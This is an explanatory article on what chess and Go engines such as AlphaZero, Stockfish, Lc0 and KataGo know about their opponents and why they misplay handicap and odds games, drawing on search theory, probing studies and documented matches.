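# What game-playing engines know about their human opponents, and how they play when giving a handicap

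## How does a game engine choose a move?

A game engine is a program that plays a board game by evaluating positions and searching ahead through possible moves. The strongest chess and Go engines have surpassed the best human players. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. A person who wants a real contest with a modern engine therefore usually takes a handicap, an advantage for the weaker player at the start. With a large enough handicap, the engine would lose to a player of its own strength and can win only because the person will make mistakes. But the usual methods for choosing a move do not depend on who the opponent is.

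Those methods rely on features that chess and Go share. Two players move in turn, both see the whole board, and one player's win is the other's loss. In chess, each side has sixteen pieces on a board of 64 squares and tries to attack the enemy king so that it cannot escape. Many games end in a draw. In Go, the players place black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19, and a stone stays where it is unless the opponent surrounds and removes it. Players score one point for each intersection they occupy or surround at the end, and the higher total wins.

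*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, gives around 35 possible moves for a typical position in chess and around 250 in Go. Chess has about 10^47 possible positions, and Go has about 10^170. No computer can follow every line of play to the end, so an engine looks ahead a limited number of moves and estimates how good the resulting positions are.

### Minimax and tree search

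Minimax is the rule of choosing the move whose outcome is best when the opponent gives the strongest reply. Plaat illustrates it with a small game in which the engine has three moves, the opponent has three replies to each, and a number shows how good each resulting position is for the engine.

| Engine's move | Values after the three replies | Value if the opponent replies best |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6, 1, 2 | 1 |
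| Second | 3, 4, 2 | 2 |
| Third | 1, 6, 5 | 1 |

The opponent wants a low number and will pick the lowest in each row. The engine compares these lowest values, 1, 2 and 1, and plays the second move, giving up any chance of the 6 that both other moves offer. Against someone who replied at random, the third move would be better, since its values average 4 and the second move's average 3. The choice of the second move depends entirely on the opponent's skill, and Plaat writes in a footnote that in minimax "our opponent is just as smart as we are".

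The engine gets these numbers by looking ahead, a process called tree search. The current position is the root of the tree, each legal move is a branch, and each reply branches again. At some depth the engine stops and estimates how good the position is. Traditional chess engines do this with a formula, mainly by counting the pieces. They also skip branches that cannot affect the result. Suppose an engine has found one safe move and is checking a second. If the first reply it examines wins the engine's queen for nothing, it can reject the second move without looking at the other replies. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, gives the same result as a full minimax search, and in the best case it examines only about a thousand end positions in a tree with a million.

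The newer design comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with the same algorithm. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a search that grows its tree unevenly, one position at a time. Each step, called a playout, starts at the root and walks down the tree. At every position, the search chooses a move using a formula that balances three preferences, for moves with few visits so far, moves that a neural network rates as likely to be worth playing, and moves that led to good positions in earlier playouts. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it, and the result goes into the running average of every move along the path. In match play, after a fixed number of playouts, the engine makes the move with the most visits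 at the root. During training, AlphaZero used 800 playouts per move.

Suppose capturing a pawn looks good at first, so the early playouts explore that move. One of them reaches a reply that wins the engine's rook. Later playouts keep returning to that reply because it is good for the opponent. This lowers the capture's average score, and the search shifts to other moves.

This kind of search is slow and selective. In the chess tests by Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero examined 80 thousand positions a second and the traditional engine Stockfish 70 million, and AlphaZero won the hundred-game match without losing a game. AlphaZero's search also averages the evaluations below a move, whereas strict minimax takes the single value that best play leads to. Silver and colleagues prefer the average because the network's errors tend to cancel out in it, while minimax carries the largest error up to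 the root. The two methods differ less in their assumptions about the opponent than this suggests, because playouts concentrate on the opponent's best replies, which moves the average towards the minimax value as the number of playouts grows.

### Policy, value, self-play and win probability

The network that guides the search takes in a position and outputs a policy and a value. The policy gives each move a probability of being worth playing. The value is a single number for how good the position is for the player to move. If the opponent has left a queen undefended, for example, the policy might put 90% on capturing it and spread the other 10% over about thirty other legal moves, and the value might be close to its maximum. The policy keeps the search narrow because playouts seldom go to moves with a tiny probability, and the search can stop early because it uses the value instead of playing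 out the rest of the game.

The network learns to produce both outputs through self-play, in which it trains on games against copies of itself. AlphaZero began with random moves and played 44 million games of chess and 21 million of Go, using the same search to choose moves for both sides. After each game, every position in it receives a label *z*, which is +1 if the player to move won, −1 if that player lost, and 0 for a draw. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error (*z* − *v*)², where *v* is the value it gave the position, and to bring the policy closer to the share of playouts that each move received in the search. The mean minimizes the average squared error, so *v* comes to approximate the average result of games that continued from similar positions.

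In those games, copies of the network play each other. Suppose White gives up a pawn in the opening for an attack. If the copies have learned to repel the attack and win with the extra pawn, the opening will have a low value for White. This is true even if nearly every human defender would go wrong, because no humans played in the games that set that value.

Win probability is the engine's estimate of its chance of winning from a position, assuming both sides continue to play in a certain way. When a Go engine that learned from self-play shows 70% for Black, this means roughly that Black would win 70 of 100 games if two copies of the engine played on from there. AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go, estimated this probability directly. Because chess games can be drawn, Silver and colleagues had its successor, AlphaZero, estimate the expected outcome on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).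 An expected outcome of 0.2 could mean 40% wins, 40% draws and 20% losses, which is an expected score of 60% if a draw counts as half a point, as it does in chess tournaments.

If an engine maximises only its probability of winning, a Go victory by half a point counts as much as one by fifty. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, an open-source engine with much the same design as AlphaZero. KataGo's search maximises the result plus a smaller reward for the difference in points. Wu added this reward partly to improve KataGo's play in handicap games.

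### Handicaps and ratings

In a Go handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board, traditionally two to nine on marked points. Among amateurs, each stone makes up for about one rank of difference in strength, so a player four ranks stronger than the opponent gives four stones.

Komi is a smaller adjustment that is also used in games without a handicap. Black moves first in Go, which is an advantage, so White receives extra points at the final count, usually 6.5 in Japan and Korea and 7.5 in China. If Black finishes with 184 points on the board and White with 177, White wins by half a point under a komi of 7.5. Handicap games normally reduce komi to 0.5, just enough to prevent a tie. Players can also use komi as a handicap by lowering it or giving the points to Black.

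In chess, the stronger player gives a handicap by starting with one or more pieces missing, which is called giving odds. The conventional scale rates a pawn at 1, a knight or bishop at 3, a rook at 5 and the queen at 9, so a player who gives knight odds starts three points behind. Between strong, evenly matched players, that deficit normally loses the game. Odds were common in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when masters played amateurs for money, and have returned mainly in matches between people and engines.

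Elo ratings measure the difference in strength that a handicap is supposed to cancel. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised them for chess, and engine developers use them as well. If two players have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the expected score of the first is

*E*₁ = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400)).

Players with equal ratings are each expected to score 50%. A lead of 100 points raises the expected score to 64%, a lead of 200 to 76%, and a lead of 400 to 91%. After each game a player's rating changes by *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is the actual score, *E* is the expected score, and *K* sets the size of the step. Plaat gives 16 as the typical *K* for masters and 32 for weak players. With *K* at 16, a master who beats someone rated 200 points higher gains about 12 points, while the favourite would have gained about 4 by winning. Ratings are comparable only within the group of players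 whose games produced them, so an engine's rating from matches against other engines does not translate directly into results against people.

An Elo prediction and an engine's win probability can differ widely for the same game, because the Elo formula uses only the players' ratings and the engine uses only the position on the board. Before the first move of an even game, an engine that learned from self-play will show a win probability near 50%, even if its opponent is rated 400 points lower and the Elo formula predicts that the engine will score 91%.

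### Where the opponent enters the calculation

An engine's assumptions about its opponent affect its choice of move through the replies that its search considers. An AlphaZero-style engine uses the same network and the same selection rule for both colours. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of that field, says that the program can "model the opponent using its own policy, but with the roles reversed". A mistake that people often make but the network would not gets a low policy probability and few playouts, so it hardly affects the average.

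The value also depends on the assumption that the opponent plays like the engine. Even if someone changed the search so that the opponent made human replies, the value at the end of each line would still be an estimate of how the game would end if two copies of the network played it out.

The opponent's strength would matter little to an engine that played perfectly, because a move that wins against every reply also wins against a weak one. Plaat notes that when the values of positions are only approximations, it may be reasonable to assume an opponent with another style of play. Some chess engines have a crude setting for this, called contempt, which treats the opponent as weaker and adjusts the value of positions to match. A more complete method would replace the value of the single best reply with a weighted average of the values of all the replies the opponent might make. Plaat traces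 this rule, called expectimax, to a 1966 publication by Donald Michie. It is usually used in games with dice or cards, where the weights are the probabilities of each roll or draw.

An invented example shows how much the choice of move can depend on the assumption. The engine is losing and has two moves. One is solid and keeps the game going. The other sets a trap that only one reply refutes, and any other reply lets the engine take over the game.

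| Move | Engine's chance against best play | Engine's chance against this human |
|---|---|---|
| Solid | 2% | 5% |
| Trap | 0.5% | 0.5% if the human finds the refutation, 80% if not |

Minimax compares 2% with 0.5% and picks the solid move. Now suppose that this human finds the refutation 60% of the time. The trap then wins

0.60 × 0.5% + 0.40 × 80% = 0.3% + 32% = 32.3%

of the games, more than six times as many as the solid move. For a human who finds the refutation with probability *p*, the trap wins 0.005*p* + 0.80(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 0.80 − 0.795*p*. The two moves are equally good when

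0.80 − 0.795*p* = 0.05, so *p* = 0.75 / 0.795 ≈ 0.943.

The trap is the better move unless the human finds the refutation more than about 94% of the time. The threshold is so high because, compared with the solid move, the trap gains the engine 75 percentage points when the human falls for it and loses only 4.5 when the human sees through it.

An engine with a comfortable lead usually does better to play a solid move than to set a trap. Suppose the solid move wins 95% of games, while the trap wins 99% if the human misses the refutation and 50% if they find it. The trap is then the better choice only if the human misses the refutation more than nine times in ten.

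An engine doing this arithmetic in the losing position would need numbers that self-play does not give it. The 60% is a prediction of what a particular person will do at one moment. The 5% for the solid move also depends on the person, since it is higher than 2% only because the human may go wrong later. An engine that had the prediction but kept its self-play value of 2% for the solid move would put the break-even point at 0.78 / 0.795, or about 98%. It would then set the trap even against a human who finds the refutation 96% of the time, although the solid move is better against that person.

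## Which facts about the opponent reach the engine?

To predict how often a particular person will miss a refutation, an engine would need information about that person. A standard engine receives very little of the information that a human professional usually has. Before a match, the professional knows that the opponent is human, and knows the opponent's rating, favourite openings and past games. During play, the professional can also see both clocks and knows the agreed handicap.

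### What other software can send to a chess engine

A chess engine normally relies on a separate program to display the game. The two exchange text commands, usually in a format called the Universal Chess Interface (UCI). Shredder Chess' *Description of the universal chess interface (UCI)* (2006) defines a command, UCI_Opponent, that gives the engine the opponent's name, title and Elo rating, and whether the opponent is a human or a computer. One of its examples is Kasparov, entered as a human grandmaster rated 2800. Programmers can still send these details with common tools such as the library documented in python-chess' *UCI/XBoard engine communication*.

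An engine does not have to use the facts it receives about its opponent. Under UCI, engines should ignore any command they do not recognise, and the list of options in Stockfish's *UCI & Commands* has no entry for the opponent. The UCI_Elo option sets the strength of Stockfish itself, not the opponent's rating, so that people can play against a weaker engine, with a range of 1320 to 3190.

The opponent's clock does reach the engine. The software that requests each move can also send the time both players have left, in milliseconds. Stockfish's documentation lists these times among the limits on search time. A person with five seconds left is much more likely to blunder than one with an hour, but the position the engine evaluates doesn't include the clock.

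UCI has no command for telling an engine which openings its opponent has memorised, though it does have a setting for the engine's own opening book, a stored list of moves for the start of the game. It doesn't pass on past games either. The command that announces a new game clears whatever Stockfish stored during its previous search, and according to the python-chess documentation, UCI engines do not even receive the result when a game ends. Someone who has found a winning line against the engine can try it again the next day, and the engine will have no record of the first attempt.

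### What the engine uses to evaluate a position

None of the inputs to AlphaZero's network describes the players. The network receives the position as a stack of grids the size of the board, each marking one kind of fact. Silver and colleagues list 119 grids for chess. Of these, 112 show where each side's pieces are and whether the position has occurred before, with 14 grids for the current position and 14 for each of the seven before it. The other seven give the colour to move, the number of moves played, the castling rights and the number of moves without progress. The 17 grids for Go show both sides' stones over the same number of positions and the colour to move. They leave out komi, so the network could not detect a handicap given by changing it.

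Lc0 (Leela Chess Zero) is an open-source chess engine that follows AlphaZero's design. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* page, its network also takes in the current position and up to seven earlier ones. Lc0's optional settings for the players' ratings adjust the network's output and are not among its inputs.

The original KataGo network received more information about the game, but none about the opponent. Wu lists 18 inputs for each intersection, including the stones, the last five moves and certain capturing tactics. Another ten inputs cover the game as a whole, including komi and the rules. Later KataGo networks have an extra input that indicates which side is stronger.

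Stockfish now evaluates positions with a small neural network instead of a formula. The Stockfish team's announcement of version 19, released in 2026, describes the network's features in terms of pawn pairs and threats, which are facts about the board. The engine can also display the chances of a win, draw and loss, but these model games that Stockfish plays against itself. Users could once set its contempt, but Stéphane Nicolet, a Stockfish developer, removed the option in June 2021 (NCM, *Dev Builds » 20210621-2058*, 2021).

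The table shows what each engine receives. For KataGo it covers the original network unless it says otherwise.

| Fact | AlphaZero | Stockfish | Lc0 | KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent is human | No | No | No | No |
| The opponent's rating | No | No | Optional setting | No |
| The opponent's clock | No | Only to limit search time | Only to limit search time | Not in the network |
| Memorised openings | No | No | No | No |
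| Past games | No | No | No | No |
| Recent moves in this game | Last 8 positions | To detect repetitions | Last 8 positions | Last 5 moves |
| Handicap: the position is bad | Yes, except komi | Yes | Yes | Yes, including komi |
| Handicap: the opponent is weaker | No | No | Optional setting | Later networks only |

### The two meanings of a handicap

The last two rows separate facts that a human player learns together. A grandmaster who gives knight odds can see that the position is bad because a knight is missing. The grandmaster also knows that the opponent accepted the knight because they are weaker, so the game may be roughly even.

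The board position shows that the engine is at a disadvantage, but not that it gave a handicap. A chess engine giving knight odds receives a line of text listing the pieces on each square, with one knight fewer than usual. In Go, a board with two black stones and White to move looks the same whether White gave a handicap or passed on the first turn.

A missing knight can still be a clue to the opponent's strength if the two are linked in the network's training games. When people choose odds to match their abilities, the side without the knight wins fairly often because that side is usually the better player. A network that learned values from such games would rate the starting position as close to even without any information about ratings. In self-play, both sides are equally strong, so the side without the knight nearly always loses and the network learns only that a missing knight is bad.

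### Why self-play gives no reason to learn the opponent's strength

Recent moves are the only row of the table that could reveal how well the opponent plays, since a person who has just made two clumsy moves will probably make more. AlphaZero, Lc0 and KataGo all take several recent moves as input, so in principle their networks could estimate the opponent's strength from them.

An invented example shows when training would reward this. Suppose half of a network's training opponents are as strong as it is and half are much weaker. From a certain position, it wins 10% of games against the equal opponents and 60% against the weak ones. The weak opponents have made a visible blunder within the last few moves 30% of the time, and the equal ones 5% of the time. If there has been a blunder, the probability that the opponent is weak is

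(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.857,

and the network's chance of winning is

0.857 × 60% + 0.143 × 10% ≈ 53%.

Without a blunder, the same calculation gives about 31%. A network that did not use the recent moves would estimate 35% in both cases and make larger errors on average. Training reduces those errors, so it would push the network towards detecting blunders.

In self-play between equals, the proportion of weak opponents is zero. Replacing the first 0.5 in the formula with zero makes the probability of a weak opponent zero, whatever the recent moves were. The estimate stays at 10% with or without a blunder, so a network would not become more accurate by learning to judge its opponent.

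Self-play games do contain bad moves. During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to its search and sometimes plays a move other than the one with the most playouts. KataGo searches fully on only about a quarter of its turns and much more briefly on the rest. But a bad move caused by noise or a short search is little help in predicting the next move, because the same network chooses that move too, with the noise or search length randomized again. Training data can also include games by older, weaker versions of the network. A network could learn from these games that both players are weak, but not that one is weaker than the other.

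KataGo's network is trained to predict the opponent's next move. Wu added this task because it helps the network learn, and the engine never uses the prediction to choose a move. The opponent in training is another copy of KataGo, so the network learns to predict KataGo's replies.

KataGo's author, writing as lightvector in *KataGo new run* on a Go forum, also explained that both sides normally look for positions that would be favourable "if the rest of the game were played by equal players". He later added an input for unequal strength, which worked only because he also added training games between unequal sides, where the input helped to predict the winner.

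Experiments in other games support the argument. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed strategies drawn at random, without being told which it faced. Agents trained on the fixed strategies learned to work out an opponent's strategy during a game and adapt to it. Agents trained only against another learner ended up betraying each other, and Weis and colleagues argue that they had no incentive to learn to adapt without varied opponents. That result is indirect because the experiment measured cooperation, not what the agents had worked out about each other.

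*Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a study of a card game with hidden cards, compared agents that differed in how often they trained against fixed opponents instead of earlier versions of themselves. The agents that met fixed opponents in nearly 60% of their late training games did best against all four outside opponents (a random player, a rule-based program and two language models), but they finished near the bottom in a playoff among the trained agents. Varied training helped against unfamiliar opponents, though the agents may have learned moves that work against many styles without identifying whom they faced.

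### Three senses of "represents"

An engine can represent a fact about its opponent in three ways, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

A fact is an **explicit input** if someone supplies it to the engine, as with komi in Wu's network. The list of inputs shows which facts the engine receives this way, although the engine may make little use of them.

A **learned internal variable** represents a fact about the opponent that nobody supplies, but that the network computes from other inputs because it helps with the training task. Researchers look for such a variable in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. To test whether the variable affects the engine's moves, they change those numbers and see whether the moves change.

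An engine may play as if it had information about its opponent, but possibly for another reason. Wu notes that strong players in many strategy games prefer simple moves when they are winning and look for complications when they are losing, and that KataGo's design allows its network to take the state of the whole board into account in this way. If KataGo starts a fight early in a two-stone handicap game, it may therefore seem to be testing a weaker player when it is responding only to being behind. It would start the same fight against an equally strong opponent with the same handicap.

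### Karvonen's skill probe

Networks trained on human games can learn to estimate a player's strength without being given ratings. The best-known demonstration is Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024). Karvonen trained two small language models, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million games from the website Lichess. Each game was a string of text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the models learned to predict the next character. They received no ratings, rules or picture of the board.

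Karvonen then tested whether a linear probe could predict White's rating from a model's activations. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Because the probe is so simple, its success suggests that the model has already computed most of the answer.

The first probe estimated White's rating between turns 25 and 35 and was wrong by 150 points on average. This result was not very informative, because most games involved players rated between 1550 and 1900, and a probe on a model with random weights was wrong by only 215 points. Karvonen therefore switched to an easier task, classifying whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050.

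| Model | Correct, trained | Correct, random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | 90.5% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers | 88.6% | 70.2% |

The gap of about 20 percentage points is the evidence that training produced an estimate of skill. The skill probe was most accurate at the final layer, whereas piece positions were easiest to read at an earlier layer. Karvonen suggests that the model computes the possible moves and the player's skill in parallel, then uses the skill estimate to choose a move.

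To test whether the estimate affected play, Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. He then added or subtracted this difference while the model played Stockfish at its lowest level. Subtracting it cut the larger model's score from 69.6% to 11.9%, while adding it raised the score only to 72.3%. When each game began from a position reached by 20 random moves, adding it helped much more, raising the larger model's score from 16.7% to 43.2%. The improvement is better evidence than the drop that the estimate affects play, since almost any crude interference could make a model play worse.

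A strange board can also indicate how skilled the players are. The skill probe classified 99.4% of the games with random positions as the work of weak players. Karvonen suggests that the model played badly after 20 senseless moves because it predicted that the senseless play would continue.

These models differ from AlphaZero in the two ways that matter for the argument about self-play. The players in their training games varied in strength, and knowing a player's strength helped to predict the next move. The models were also trained to imitate players rather than to win, so they didn't use the skill estimate to find the move most likely to beat a player.

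### Later studies of skill inside networks

A much simpler method can also infer skill from the moves. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) describes a separate statistical model of short move sequences for each skill group. The method assigns a game to the group whose model gives the moves the highest probability. The record of a game therefore contains information about strength that a network could learn to use.

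Recent human-imitation networks, which predict the moves people play, receive ratings directly. In Maia-3 (*Chessformer*, 2026), each player's rating becomes a list of 128 numbers, and the network receives both lists along with every square of the board. Each list is a mix of two learned lists, one for a rating of 0 and one for 5000, so the list for a player rated 1500 is 70% the first and 30% the second. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised the rating from 700 to 2500 and switched off small parts of Maia-3 one at a time to see which affected a move. At higher ratings, the parts that affected the move were deeper in the network. For knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, their average depth increased by 0.88 layers in a network with eight.

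A rating can change a network's moves without changing much of its internal representation of the board. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied the earlier Maia-2 on positions where it blunders at a low rating and finds the best move at a high one. They trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces. The probes were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy barely varied with the rating. Retraining only the final layer raised how often the network found the best move at ratings below 1200 from 14.4% to 82.8%. At the low setting, Maia-2 still represented the threat internally but did not use it to choose a move. The study always gave both players the same rating, so it did not test the effect of the opponent's rating alone.

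Training a network to win can also lead it to represent facts about the opponent when they are useful. *IRumAI* (2026) reports using a linear probe to predict a rummy opponent's hidden cards from the internal activations of a network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Over 6,000 games against three kinds of rule-based opponent, the 13 cards the probe rated likeliest included a larger share of the opponent's actual hand than those picked by simple card counting, by 9.9 percentage points. The network had apparently learned to draw conclusions from the cards the opponent picked up and discarded.

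A similar probe could test whether KataGo or Lc0 has learned anything about an opponent's strength. The probe would have to do clearly better on the trained network than on one with random weights, and changing the activations it reads would have to change how the engine plays. Accuracy above chance would not be enough, because the inputs include recent moves, and Karvonen's probes reached about 70% on untrained models.

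## Why do strong engines misplay when they start from a handicap?

An engine with no estimate of its opponent's strength plays a handicap game as if it were in a bad position against an equally strong opponent. This can lead to bad moves in three ways. The win probabilities of different moves may be so close that small errors in the estimates determine which one it picks. The engine may reject moves that would work against a person because its search assumes the opponent will reply correctly. Its network may also misjudge the position because few of its training games looked like it. All three can happen in the same game, so a loss alone rarely shows the cause.

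### When every move loses

Against perfect play, every move in a lost position has the same value, a loss. Networks trained by self-play still give the moves different win probabilities, because copies of the network make mistakes, but near zero the differences are very small. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, describe a Go engine designed around this problem. They model the win probability *P* as an S-shaped curve:

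*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*d* + *x*))).

Here *d* is the number of points by which the engine expects to win, counting komi, and *x* is the engine's bonus points, normally zero. The number β sets how steep the curve is and tends to be high near the end of a game, when few remaining moves could change the score.

Suppose β is 0.3 and one move is two points better than another. In a level game, those two points raise the win probability from 50% to 65%. If the engine is 15 points behind, they raise it only from 1.1% to 2.0%, so an error of one percentage point in the network's estimates can make the worse move look better. The slope of the curve is β*P*(1 − *P*), which is largest at 50% and close to zero at both ends. Morandin and colleagues compare this to the vanishing gradient, where the signal used to train a neural network becomes too small to be useful.

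Tree search does not reliably correct these errors. When moves have almost equal scores, the policy largely determines where the playouts go, so the engine tends to play the move its network would have picked without searching.

In *Human vs AI handicap go*, a discussion among Lc0 users, Smith (2019) argues that an engine gets little information from its playouts when one side is almost certain to win. Smith estimates that only about 2% of playouts help to compare moves at a win probability of 1% or 99%, while all of them do in an even position. This estimate applies to older engines, which continued each playout to the end of the game. AlphaZero-style engines end each playout with a network's evaluation of the position instead, but their training has a similar weakness. If 99 of every 100 games from some type of position end in a loss, the results contain little information about which moves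 were better.

The curve is equally flat near 100%, where Morandin and colleagues measured the effect. Leela Zero, an open-source Go engine that maximises its win probability, won all 200 of its games as White against a much weaker network. SAI, set to play for points, won 194 of 200 against the same network. Two strong amateurs then examined 20 wins by each engine without knowing which engine had played. Leela Zero had won by 6.3 points on average and SAI by 16.0. The amateurs found no wasteful moves by the winner in 11 of Leela Zero's games and 18 of SAI's. Wasting points does little harm when an engine is far ahead, but it makes a comeback harder when the engine is far behind, because the weaker opponent must then make larger mistakes.

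### Traps and exchanges

Even perfectly accurate win probabilities would be wrong for a handicap game, because they describe a game between equals. In the earlier example, an engine using them would reject the trap, which won 32% of games against the human. Predicting human mistakes well would also move the estimates away from the flat part of the curve.

In chess, the assumption that the opponent will play correctly also affects exchanges. When one side has an extra queen, each equal exchange makes the win simpler. A person giving queen odds therefore keeps pieces on the board to give the opponent more chances to go wrong. An engine that assumes correct play evaluates the position as lost with or without the exchange, so it has little reason to avoid exchanging.

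In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal played Stockfish 14 at several odds to see how far extra resources could make up for a difference in ability. Stockfish ran at Lichess's highest level, with one second of calculation per move. An online calculator converted titotal's Lichess ratings to about 1100 Elo. Stockfish 14 was rated at an estimated 3549, so the Elo formula predicts that titotal would win about one in 1.3 million games without odds.

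| Missing from Stockfish's side | Games described | titotal's approximate win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10, with 1 loss | 90% |
| Both bishops | 4, with 2 wins and 2 losses | 50% |
| One rook | About 20 losses before a draw, then about 30 more games before a win | 2% |

At knight odds, titotal played a few games and lost them all.

titotal's strategy was to protect every piece, check for simple tactical threats and exchange whenever possible. With queen odds, titotal began with 39 points of material against 30, an advantage of 30%. Exchanging all the knights and bishops would make it 27 against 18, an advantage of 50%. Stockfish still won pawns and pieces through tactics, but it did not have enough pieces left to turn those gains into a win. Giving Stockfish more time and search depth made no obvious difference, and titotal won easily at queen odds.

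Rook odds were much harder for titotal because a rook starts in the corner and usually enters the game late, so the opening was in effect played on equal terms. By the time the extra rook could take part, Stockfish had usually won back much of the material. In one game, only one rook move would have kept titotal's advantage. titotal avoided two moves that would have lost the rook to a knight, but chose another that let Stockfish give check with the knight and then attack the king and rook at once with a bishop. An engine that assumes correct replies can therefore still set traps, but only when the trap is also its best move against a correct reply.

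The missing queen alone cannot explain why Stockfish lost to titotal nine times in ten. Extra material is worth less to weaker players because they give back more of their advantage through blunders. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, values an extra knight at about 1,000 Elo points for players near international master level, 600 for a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old. A queen should therefore be worth relatively little to a player as weak as titotal. An odds engine built from Lc0 also later held its own at queen odds against players rated 2000 or more.

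### The missing bishops

Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* describes a different kind of error, which the team found when it first tried ordinary networks at piece odds. The networks played worse the more material they were missing, even with the engine's contempt setting turned on. Missing bishops caused the most trouble. The network "seemed to hallucinate them back into existence" and neglected the pawn weaknesses that their absence left.

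A bishop always stays on squares of one colour. When a pawn advances, it leaves behind squares it can no longer guard, and a bishop on squares of that colour often guards them instead. In normal openings both bishops are on the board, so a network can learn that a pawn arrangement is safe without learning that its safety depends on a bishop. This likely explains what the Lc0 team saw, though the team did not examine the network's activations to test it.

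The number of missing pieces doesn't reliably indicate how unfamiliar a position is. The Lc0 team excludes single-bishop odds from its standard set of challenges because one missing bishop creates an unrealistic imbalance between light and dark squares that lasts well beyond the opening. Removing both bishops takes away more material but keeps the light and dark squares balanced.

Stockfish may have had similar trouble in titotal's games. The Lc0 team values the two bishops together at 7.0 points and a rook at 4.6, with each point worth about 70 Elo, so an opponent should perform about 170 Elo better at two-bishop odds than at rook odds. titotal won 50% of games at two-bishop odds and 2% at rook odds, which implies a gap of about 680 Elo. But the 50% comes from two wins in four games, which is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. A rate near the low end would explain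 most of the discrepancy.

### Unfamiliar positions or a perfect opponent?

People who discussed titotal's games online disagreed about which problem mattered more. Some pointed out that Stockfish had not trained on games in which it started a queen down, so its evaluations might be poor in such games. Others replied that even perfect evaluations would not help an engine that ignores its opponent's weaknesses. One participant expected the assumption of a perfect opponent to matter more, because networks usually work well on positions somewhat different from those in training.

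Lc0's contempt setting is some evidence for that view, because it doesn't change the network. With contempt, some ordinary networks played well enough when giving odds from selected positions for the team to offer them as public opponents. The best settings for larger odds were close to those for knight odds, and the team concluded that contempt mainly allowed reasonable opening play and avoided forced exchanges, whatever the size of the handicap. But the trouble with the bishops appeared in tests that already used contempt, so correcting the assumption about the opponent was not enough to fix it.

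Todd Freitag's reply to Smith supports the other view. Freitag observed that older Lc0 networks were tough opponents at material odds and newer ones were not, perhaps because the newer ones resigned lost positions during self-play and so trained on few of them. Both generations learned from games between equals, so their assumptions about the opponent cannot explain the difference. However, Freitag gave no results, and the networks also differed in other ways.

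The Leela Chess Zero team's later success with a dedicated odds network does not settle why engines misplay at odds, because the new training changed two things at once. It made positions with missing pieces familiar, and it made the game results reflect a weaker opponent's mistakes, since the network learned from games in which White was the stronger player. The team reports that this network no longer needs contempt, chooses reasonable moves with fewer playouts and plays better at large odds, especially with several pieces missing.

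Training two more networks could help show which explanation matters more. One would train on odds games between equals, so that it learned how to arrange its pawns without bishops but would still play as if its opponent would reply correctly. The other would train on games between unequal players from the normal starting position. If the first network played better than the second when giving odds, familiarity with the positions would matter more than experience of games between unequal players. The comparison would work best at small odds, because at queen odds between equals the side without a queen would lose almost every game, and the first network would have too few wins by that side to learn from.

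### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

Go engines have sometimes collapsed without giving any handicap. Lee Sedol lost the first three games of his even match against AlphaGo in 2016. In the fourth, he played move 78 into a gap between black stones in the centre. AlphaGo answered badly, made further bad moves and resigned after move 180. According to Macau Daily Times, Lee said the program had responded to an unexpected move as if it had a bug. In an interview that Yeo (2019) reproduces in the Korean newspaper *My Daily*, he called move 78 a trick that should have failed against an accurate reply.

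AlphaGo's first mistake seems to have come from underestimating a move that Lee played. If a network gives a good move a very low policy probability, the search may examine it too little to find the right reply. In that case, the assumption that the opponent will play as the engine would makes the imagined opponent too weak. An excessively strong imagined opponent cannot explain the mistake. The flat part of the win-probability curve cannot explain it either, because the game turned in Lee's favour only after AlphaGo's bad replies.

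The bad moves that followed are easier to connect with losing. Stephen McHenry, another participant in Smith's discussion, suggested an old explanation, the horizon effect, for HanDol's defeat in 2019, and it would also fit these moves. An engine searches only so far ahead. If it inserts a threat that the opponent must answer, the threat and the reply use up some of the search depth, and the loss may then lie beyond the last position the engine examines. The threat then scores better than a calm defensive move. A person can often answer it easily, so the engine has wasted a move or made its position worse. The engine chose the threat without estimating how likely the opponent was to go wrong, even though it can look like a trap.

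### HanDol's two handicap games

Lee Sedol's retirement match in December 2019 was a more direct test. He played HanDol, an engine developed by the Korean company NHN. *Korean AI 'Handol' VS Chinese AI 'Jueyi'* (Lee, 2020) reports that each new version of HanDol won more than 90% of its games against the previous one. HanDol had also beaten five leading Korean professionals, including Shin Jin-seo. In the first game, Lee Sedol played Black and started with two stones on the board.

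The two-stone handicap was smaller than it sounds. Lantz explains in *go lives* that it amounts to White passing once after Black's first move. HanDol also received 7.5 points of komi instead of the usual half point. According to Yeo (2019), the program always took 7.5 points as White and its makers could not change this, perhaps because it had trained that way.

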